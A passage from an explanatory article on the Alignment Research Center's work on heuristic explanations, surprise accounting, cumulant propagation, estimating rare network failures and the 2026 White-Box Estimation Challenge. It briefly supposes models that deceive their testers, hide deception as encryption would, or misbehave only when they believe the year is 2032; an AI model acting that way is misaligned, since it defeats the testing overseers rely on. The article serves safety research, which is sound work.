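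Whether such a proof exists depends on the network. Adding up 10,000 fixed errors is easy, and the sum proves that they cancel. But in a network, the errors usually change with the input. A prover might find a general reason why they always cancel, if there is one. If they cancel only by coincidence on each input, the proof has to repeat the sum for every input or assume the worst case. Gross thinks there is a theoretical limit to how tight a bound a proof of a given length can give, and that this limit accounts for much of the difference between the current bounds and perfect accuracy.

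Nobody knows how close the current proofs are to that limit. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-interpretable description of why errors fail to compound. A short description that only a computer could use could still exist. If strong AI provers searched for one and kept finding only loose bounds, that would support ARC's view, although a failed search can't show that no short proof exists.

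AI provers may have a larger effect on what people choose to prove. Gross told Filan that it usually makes more sense to prove things about an AI system's outputs than about the system itself. In a critical application, a general model could write a much simpler program to do the job and a proof that the program is safe. Even a modest theorem about software can rule out a lot. If a web browser provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", no attacker can use it to run arbitrary code, since that code could print a document.

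Filan objected that simple programs still can't do some important jobs. Airliners have human pilots and airports have human controllers, partly because nobody has written a program that does everything they do. If only a large, messy network can do a job well, replacing it with a simple program would make performance worse. Gross accepted that this might happen. A proof would then require an AI system that understood the job and could explain why its way of doing it was safe.

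## How heuristic explanations are built and scored by surprise

A heuristic argument treats small errors with no known pattern as unrelated and guesses that they mostly cancel, whereas a proof has to assume the worst about them. The guess may be wrong, but an unexplained part of the network no longer makes the result useless. ARC's first proposal for scoring such arguments, surprise accounting, adds up how improbable a behavior still looks given the argument and how many coincidences the argument itself relies on.

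### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone can estimate the probabilities of two events, A and B, but knows nothing about how they are related. The default guess is that they are independent:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

For two quantities X and Y, the corresponding guess is that the average of their product, E[XY], equals E[X] × E[Y]. This is a default guess, used until someone notices a relation between X and Y. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) names this rule and credits the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it.

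For example, suppose a program computes two bits, and each is 1 half the time. With no further information, we would estimate the chance that both are 1 as 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we then learn that the program copies the second bit from the first, the estimate rises to 1/2. If we learn instead that the second bit is always the opposite of the first, the estimate falls to 0.

Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². One correction is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same first estimate for x and x + 1 fails completely, because one of them is always even.

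Even an estimate that looks certain can be wrong. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but if sums of two cubes were unrelated to single cubes, it would have infinitely many with probability 1. They would be rare, with about one for a and b up to 100 and two up to 10,000. In fact, any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so the lack of small solutions rules out large ones.

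Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability of 1 covered only chance, not the possibility that someone would overturn the argument. Likewise, a heuristic estimate of how often an AI model fails would not include the probability that something is missing from the argument.

They think such failures are uncommon. They took a random sample of the 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since there is no formal definition to keep their own bias out of the judgment.

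### Passing estimates through a network

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Mean propagation, one of the simplest, estimates the average value at each step of a calculation in turn and ignores all relations between steps.

In a small example layer, the two inputs, z₁ and z₂, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit computes a = z₁ + z₂, another computes b = 1 + z₂, and the output is their product, ab. The mean of a is 0 and the mean of b is 1, so mean propagation estimates the average output as 0 × 1 = 0.

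This is wrong because z₂ affects both units. Covariance propagation also keeps track of covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together, and uses the exact rule

E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Here the covariance is 1, the variance of the shared z₂, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is the true average.

A deeper calculation also requires an estimate of how a product is related to a third quantity, which the covariances between pairs don't determine. Covariance propagation assumes that all the quantities jointly follow a bell curve, which means that there are no relations beyond those between pairs. If two units each compute z₁², their true covariance is 2, but the method gives 0. It therefore estimates the average of their product as 1 when the true value is 3. Tracking relations among three or more quantities can correct such errors, but it takes more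 computation.

Even the pairs can be too many to track, since a calculation with a million steps has about 500 billion of them. An argument can then be a list of the pairs worth tracking, and no human has to understand why a pair is on it. The estimator sets the covariance of every other pair to zero. If two people offer different lists, the estimator uses both.

Setting the rest to zero can produce impossible answers, however. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y have a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

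6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z)

If the covariance of X and Z is not on the list, the estimate is −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. A better default for the covariance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are both closely related to Y. The estimate is then 0.42. Christiano and colleagues knew of no similar fix for relations among more quantities that didn't require exponentially more computation.

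They therefore considered these methods inadequate. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. Two of the properties are that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates of its terms, and that an estimate never contradicts a proof the estimator has received.

### How heuristic arguments differ from proofs and samples

A heuristic estimator produces an estimate even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a proof. Any new argument may change the estimate, unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, which is final. The estimator takes a set of arguments because one person may point out a reason for a high estimate and another a reason for a low one.

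Sampling also gives uncertain estimates, but it involves extrapolating from observed cases to unseen ones. ARC illustrates the difference with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. The average of the digits 0 to 9 is 4.5, so the best initial guess for the sum of all twenty is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Each calculation changes only its own term in the sum. Someone who treated the first digit as a representative sample would have guessed 20 × 5 = 100.

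Christiano and colleagues concede that sampling is often more convincing than heuristic arguments. If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time, and no overlooked detail of its structure can undermine that conclusion. But the test would give the same result if the program's code were scrambled beyond recognition, so it doesn't explain the behavior. Christiano and colleagues want estimators that work forward from the program's structure, because they think such estimates show why the program behaves as it does.

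### Measuring surprise in bits

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads gives 1 bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row give 10 bits. ARC scores an explanation with the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the times something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason, or the free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

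The two terms correspond roughly to the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its bound. Compact proofs have no standard way to weigh length against looseness, so a short proof with a loose bound and a long proof with a tight one can both be reasonable choices. Surprise accounting measures both terms in bits, so it can add them to rank any two explanations.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

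ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, and both receive all eight inputs. Each half has seven gates, with four feeding two and those two feeding one. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate if at least one is. NOT gates reverse some of the signals. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

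With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip. The explanation costs nothing and leaves 256 × log₂(2) = 256 bits.

The next explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally well have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so each of the 256 outputs now has a probability of 0.75. That leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107.25 bits. This is much less than 256, though the explanation is far from a proof, since an OR gate can output FALSE.

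Another explanation concerns the NOT gates. Each signal in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which gives 15 pairs. In the eight pairs where the inputs enter the circuit, exactly one signal passes through a NOT gate, while in the other seven, either both do or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair.

Paired signals therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates yet, so the estimate treats each gate's type as random. The outputs of two paired gates stay opposed if the gates are of different types, and are unrelated on average if they are of the same type. Both cases are equally likely, so the correlation halves with each layer of gates, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125.

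The last gate outputs FALSE only when both halves do. If the halves were unrelated, this would happen with probability 0.25. The correlation lowers that by 0.25 × 0.125, to 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE is 0.78125. That leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. Adding the 16 bits counted so far gives a total of about 107.17.

The full explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. On every input, one of the two halves outputs TRUE, so the circuit does too. No surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

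| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Left over (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits of surprise and removes barely more than that, but the last step would be impossible without it. ARC hopes to find explanations of networks automatically, by adjusting the free choices in an explanation in small steps that lower the total surprise. A search that discarded small gains would miss the 23-bit explanation here.

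ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The example circuit has a top half of randomly chosen gates, a bottom half that is the negation of the top, and an OR gate that joins them. These design choices fixed the same 23 features that the explanation lists, so any further structure could only have arisen by accident.

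### When a lookup table is a good explanation

A table of all 256 outputs would also predict the circuit's behavior perfectly, but if each entry is a separate coincidence, the table itself contains 256 bits of surprise, as much as having no explanation. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about proofs that check every case. Someone puzzled that a program always outputs 1 would still wonder why every check worked out.

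For other behavior, a table may be the best possible explanation. Suppose a network has memorized the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits, and training had to supply about 1,000 bits for the network to get them all right, so the table is good enough by ARC's standard. If the questions were instead whether each of 1,000 numbers is even, an account of how the network checks the last digit would probably take far fewer bits, and the table would be a poor explanation.

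The standard therefore doesn't require a network to contain an elegant algorithm. But someone who offers a table has to argue that no explanation has a lower total. In the circuit example, the author could argue this only because they knew how the circuit came about.

### An estimate for a network that finds the largest number

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, built a heuristic estimator for the kind of network that Gross and colleagues had studied with compact proofs. Wu's network takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64 and gives each possible answer a probability. The estimator predicts the network's soft accuracy, which is the average probability the network gives to the right answer.

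The estimator takes each possible largest number in turn. If it is 50, the other nine numbers are somewhere between 1 and 49, and the estimate proceeds as follows:

1. From the weights, it calculates which attention scores the 50 could get and which scores a typical smaller number could get. Apart from rounding, this step is exact.
2. It converts scores into attention weights. A number's weight depends on all ten scores, and the estimator treats these as independent.
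3. It estimates the logit for every answer. Each number contributes its attention weight times the effect it has when the head attends to it. The estimator treats the two factors as independent, although both depend on the same number.
4. It converts the logits into a probability for the right answer, 50.

Wu's estimator divides the possible values at each of these steps into ten equally likely groups and carries forward the average of each group, whereas mean propagation would carry forward a single overall average. To combine two quantities, it computes the result for all 100 pairs of group averages, sorts the results and regroups them into ten. The whole estimate takes about three seconds.

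For a fully trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value, measured by sampling, was 0.99990. A guess of 1 would have been nearly as close, so this result shows little. As a harder test, Wu made 100 damaged versions of the network by adding random noise to every weight, and compared the estimate with the measured value for each. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more groups consistently lowered them.

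| Method, for ten numbers from a range of 64 | Result | Value measured by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's estimate, trained network | 0.99992 | 0.99990 |
| Wu's estimates, 100 damaged networks | 2.5 points too high on average | varies |
| Cubic proof | at least 0.914 | 0.9988 |
| Best sub-cubic proof | at least 0.674 | 0.9988 |

Gross and colleagues ran the proofs on 151 networks of the same size. According to ARC, Wu's argument roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, which is why it comes much closer to the true accuracy. The comparison is loose because Gross and colleagues used different trained networks, allowed repeated numbers, and counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities. A proof can only understate accuracy, whereas Wu's estimator tended to overstate it, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

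Wu did not calculate the argument's total surprise. He thought it should be no more than roughly the network's number of parameters, about 8,500, and strongly suspected that it was higher. ARC's most developed estimate for a trained network therefore shows that the presumption of independence can give good estimates, but it hasn't passed the test meant to identify good explanations.

### What the bits depend on

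The count of 23 bits depends on a judgment about which circuits the author might have drawn. ARC calls this set of possible circuits a reference class. Noticing the final OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR gates are equally common. If nine gates in ten were AND gates, it would take log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Someone who knew that the author liked to build circuits from a random half and its negation would need almost no bits for the whole explanation. The natural reference class is much less obvious for a trained neural network.

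One commenter asked whether surprise accounting was just the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest description of some data. The example's author replied that the basic idea is the same but the task is different. Applying minimum description length would replace the circuit with a simpler one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas a heuristic explanation must account for why the original circuit behaves as it does. The author also acknowledged that much of the accounting was still ambiguous or informal. ARC wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some that correspond to no precise probability distribution.

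The bit count for the explanation is especially uncertain. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues suggested roughly measuring an argument's surprise by its length, but they considered this unreasonable as an exact rule because some steps are more of a coincidence than others. Counting free choices works better when an explanation is made of yes-or-no observations about gates. Nobody has an equally precise rule for the approximations in Wu's estimator.

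### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid proof always brings a person closer to the truth, no matter who supplies it, but a valid heuristic argument may not. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so learning a true fact about A has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

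Someone who wants to mislead can do this on purpose. If a sum has 100 such terms, half of them positive, revealing only the 50 positive ones moves the estimate to 50, although the true total is 0. Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose instead that a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, so the total is still 0. Each argument for a high total then adds 2 to the estimate, while an equally long argument for a low total subtracts only 1. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum of this kind whose value is finite, but debate drives the estimate to infinity.

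They replied that a heuristic estimate is a reasonable belief if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. If someone has, a person must also consider how the arguments were selected, which no estimator in their framework does. They thought that serious failures were limited to badly behaved quantities, and said that finding them everywhere would call the whole project into question. Surprise accounting offers some protection, because an explanation's free choices should add to its total surprise. Wu reasoned similarly that cherry-picking was not a concern for his own estimator, because it had few adjustable parts and he had not tuned it to match the measured accuracy.

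### A critic's partial change of mind

One mathematician spent about three months at ARC and left unconvinced that heuristic arguments could become a single theory. He accepted that assuming independence often works in number theory and statistics. But he thought this showed only that simple models are often good, not that some formal language could contain both proofs and statistical guesses.

He later changed his mind about part of this because of the no-coincidence principle, according to which any circuit property that would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance is explained by something in the circuit's structure. For example, a circuit with 100 inputs might always output 0, which a random function would do with a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. If the output depends on only three of the inputs, there is a statistical explanation, because there are just eight cases and a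 random function of three inputs would always output 0 with a probability of 1 in 256. Another circuit might always output 0 because it searches for a counterexample to a true theorem, and explaining that requires a proof. A theory of why circuits have surprising properties would need both statistical reasoning and proof.

ARC's founding paper makes a related prediction about mathematics. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 more often than 1 when divided by 4, and mathematicians later found a heuristic argument for why. Christiano and colleagues expect that any such regularity, even one nobody can prove, has a heuristic explanation.

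The mathematician remained skeptical of the stronger hopes. Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and encryption can hide the reason for a program's behavior from anyone without the key. He therefore expected heuristic arguments to be of little use against a model that hides its deception as well as good encryption would. He also thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and he recommended studying particular systems rather than universal questions about logic.

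### An accuracy condition that ARC rejected

ARC's researchers did not find a formal rule that separates good estimators from bad ones. In 2024, they published an attempt at one, based on the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

One version of this rule concerns an estimator's estimates of its own later estimates. In the square-root example, an estimator given only the digit for √101 estimates the sum as 90.5. If asked what it will estimate once it also has the digit for √102, it should answer 90.5. The researchers saw two problems with this version. A program could recognize such questions and give the required answer as a special case. Because the rule is about the estimator's own output, it also barely constrains how the estimator handles ordinary problems.

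They therefore tried a condition called accuracy, which uses the true errors over a whole distribution of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to some piece of information, X, if the average of

(true value − estimate) × X

is zero. For example, let the true value be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁. The average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁. It should have included that information.

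Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several estimates, always satisfies the condition, but the weights can be too hard to compute. The researchers considered the average product of many related bell-curve variables, which equals a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables can be paired in about 655 million ways. An argument might calculate part of this sum, and a good estimator should be able to merge two such arguments. The researchers proved that computing the regression weights efficiently would also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The most straightforward approximations also failed.

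In another case, choosing weights for accuracy led to unreasonable answers. The permanent of a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. For large tables it is very hard to compute, so the researchers looked at three simple estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. For two-by-two tables with random entries drawn from a bell curve, regression gives the first two estimates a weight of 0.8 each and the third a weight of −0.4. For a table with a single 1 and three 0s, the three estimates are 0, 0 and 0.125, so the merged estimate is −0.05, though a table with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third avoids negative answers for such tables, and the presumption of independence provides a sensible argument for doing this. However, the resulting estimate isn't accurate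 over any natural distribution of tables.

The researchers rejected accuracy for these reasons but did not define unpredictable errors precisely. They still believed that an estimator should handle sums correctly and respect proofs, but some estimators that do both behave unreasonably. By then, ARC was mostly working on a different approach, which builds a statistical model of a network's activations and uses it to answer questions about the network.

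## Whether an explanation lets an estimator match random sampling

While the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was scoring explanations in bits of surprise, it had no benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough. In 2025 it began to count an explanation as adequate if an estimator that uses it can predict a network's average behavior at least as accurately as random sampling, for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives two practical reasons for the change: researchers can check by experiment or proof whether a method passes this test, and a method that passes would help estimate how often a model fails catastrophically.

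Suppose a model causes a disaster only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is the product of the three, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the probability of disaster directly by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

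As in ARC's earlier work, no human has to understand the explanation. It can be as large as the network, because only the estimator has to use it.

### The matching sampling principle

Averaging the results of N random runs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of a single result. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so ε = 0.01 means running the network 10,000 times. If the result is 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is about 0.005.

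The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well. Let M be a network architecture, θ the weights of a particular network, and Mθ(x) the score of that network on input x. In its first version, the principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, that meet these conditions for every ε above zero:

- **Explanation length:** π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
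- **Running time:** G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Squared error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − E[Mθ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[Mθ(x)].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The limit on length keeps the compute needed for explanations low enough that they can be learned alongside the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its size could hold.

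This version has a loophole because E[Mθ(x)] is a single number. The explanation can contain that number, and G can output it without using anything about how the network works.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation has to be fixed first. The estimator then receives a random context and must estimate the average over x for that context. The condition on squared error becomes

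E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[Mθ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[Mθ(c, x)]]

where the subscripts show which input each average covers. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, far too many for the explanation to list. The estimator only has to do well on average over contexts, because a network could treat c as a program and run it. Doing well on every context would then mean predicting the behavior of the most difficult programs without any explanation of them.

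As Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the broader conjecture behind this bold principle implies that there is a way to estimate, without having two chess programs play, how often one beats the other. The estimate would have to come from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each program's strategy.

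### What "mechanistic" means

The principle would be trivial without its last condition, because sampling meets the others on average with an empty explanation. Whether the principle is nontrivial therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC has no formal definition of the word.

In ARC's example, mean propagation estimates a network's average output as 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results are evidence only about those 100 inputs. With ten-bit inputs, that is 100/1,024, or about 0.1. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects this to have a short explanation, but the estimator is not allowed to return 1 until it has received that explanation.

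The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the program, extends the rule to every part of the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, an estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated on other inputs. The rule is this strict because training optimizes a model to look good and may produce one that deceives its testers, so good behavior on the tested inputs might not carry over to others.

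The rule still lets an estimator choose at random which inputs to examine. It forbids only generalizing from those inputs to the others. Researchers have to decide case by case. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), written for a contest in estimating network outputs, leave the award to ARC's discretion and discourage heavy reliance on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

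### Why understanding should be enough to match sampling

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while mean propagation predicts 50%. About 10,000 random samples are enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator has to find the reason for the difference, and ARC describes two kinds of reason.

Parts of the circuit might use the same input, and mean propagation doesn't account for this. An explanation can identify the shared input, and the estimator can then correct its answer without running the circuit.

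Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits, and the circuit might output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations by chance. The explanation then only has to show that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can get the exact answer by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

If it has time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and assume that the rest are evenly split. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. This improvement is modest, which is why ARC conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

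### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation that exists but that nobody can find is of little use. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits, s, into weights. These bits determine the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. The principle claims that for every T there is an explaining algorithm, A, that turns the same bits into an explanation and takes at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The estimator must match sampling on average over training runs as well as contexts:

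E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

Intuitively, A runs alongside training and adds to the explanation as structure forms in the weights. If this took as long as training, it would double the total time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened but may have no short way to prove it. ARC accepts unproven explanations because the guarantee covers the explaining algorithm and the estimator together. A false explanation from another source could therefore make the estimate inaccurate, whereas the bound from a compact proof holds even if the explanation is wrong.

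### Passing cumulants through a random network

ARC began with networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. By late 2025 it could match sampling at estimating the probability that a random one-layer network outputs all zeros. Wu and colleagues then studied random MLPs with many layers. Their algorithm receives the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

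They use cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works like covariance propagation but can also track relations among three or more quantities. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a quantity's distribution is and how triples of quantities vary together. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a bell curve, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from one.

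The algorithm has four steps:

1. It chooses the highest order of cumulant to track, K, and starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, it combines the cumulants using an exact rule.
3. At each layer of neurons, it approximates the neurons' non-linear function with a polynomial and uses the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants, leaving out the higher-order terms.
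4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

Suppose two neurons receive independent inputs from a standard normal distribution and apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each output has a mean of 0.399, a variance of 0.341 and a third cumulant of 0.326. The third cumulant is positive because the outputs extend further above the mean than below it.

A neuron in the next layer takes the first output minus half of the second. The result has a mean of 0.199, a variance of 0.426 and a third cumulant of 0.286. If the neuron also applies ReLU, its true mean output is 0.323. Covariance propagation treats the result as if it followed a bell curve and estimates a mean output of 0.372. Correcting for the third cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.359. This case is hard because the neuron has only two inputs. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of inputs, which brings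 the sum much closer to a bell curve.

The computation needed to track cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, counting every ordering of the neurons. Wu and colleagues found a way to store the table of highest-order cumulants as a combination of smaller tables, which reduces the computation by a factor of about the layer's width without changing the result.

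The team also had to treat some cumulants specially. The covariance between two different neurons usually shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not. The same is true of higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When they removed the special treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

### How the estimates compare with sampling

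Running a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm matches this time on average over random weights. The version with compressed tables takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less, if the target squared error is at most about 1/n². These theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and that the network uses polynomial activation functions.

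The team tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, which the theorems don't cover. For each network, they measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, was only 1 to 10 times as efficient.

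All of these comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the team's current code, minor operations take up most of the running time, though the team expects that more engineering could fix this.

The main weakness is the dependence on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If this is right, tracking more cumulants helps when the network is much wider than it is deep, but the constant also grows with K.

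### Estimating rare failures

Low probability estimation means estimating the probability of an event too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) explains that these probabilities matter because an event that almost never happens in testing can become much more likely when conditions change.

His example is a model that behaves normally until it believes the year is 2032. Testers might be unable to write fake newspaper articles that convince it. With a good estimator, they could instead randomize the details they are unsure about, such as the president's name. One of the resulting articles might be convincing. Suppose that three neurons each check one detail and that the model misbehaves if all three are active. The estimator could detect this mechanism from the weights and assign the failure a probability, even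 if nobody had found an article that triggers it.

To test their algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a random network so that its output showed whether a value exceeded 3. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that much computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Third-order cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

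Results on trained language models were less favorable. Hilton and Gabriel Wu, who built the estimator for networks that find the largest number, had earlier studied transformers with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's top prediction would be a chosen word, using words for which that probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The most accurate method was importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event and corrects for favoring them. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activations was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Both approaches had a budget of about 100,000 runs.

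A good estimate of average loss could also replace sampled data in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

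### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition in May 2026 to improve these algorithms. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) allowed any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would be mechanistic. AIcrowd gave contestants the weights of random ReLU networks and scored their estimates by squared error, with a bonus for using less computation than permitted.

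Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers.

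An update by jamesrahenry (2026), who also wrote the survey, covers entries published up to mid-August. The best entry scored about 9 × 10⁻⁸, against roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. It ran the network on carefully spaced inputs, then corrected the result with cumulants from the early layers, and this correction reduced the error by 17.6%. The same team also built a purely mechanistic estimator, which had 77% less error than third-order cumulant propagation but about eight times as much as running the network on carefully spaced inputs.

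For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. The change reversed the earlier result, and cumulant methods beat sampling. In September, *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, described an entry based on third-order cumulant propagation with an approximate fourth order. The entry scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ on the public leaderboard, about 200 times better than sampling, and ranked tenth. Public scores were provisional because AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning entries on new networks. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November.

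The two phases fit Wu and colleagues' account of depth. The ratio of depth to width was 1 to 8 in Phase 1 and 1 to 64 in Phase 2. The network with four hidden layers in their tests also had a ratio of 1 to 64.

504aldo's entry also shows how hard it is to decide whether a method is "mechanistic". It doesn't sample, but its rule for the fourth-order cumulants uses 16 constants fitted to eight of the contest's networks, and 504aldo says it is an open question why the rule works. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction. ARC had encouraged contestants to use AI, partly to find out whether its problems were now specific enough for AI systems to make progress on.

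### What trained networks would require

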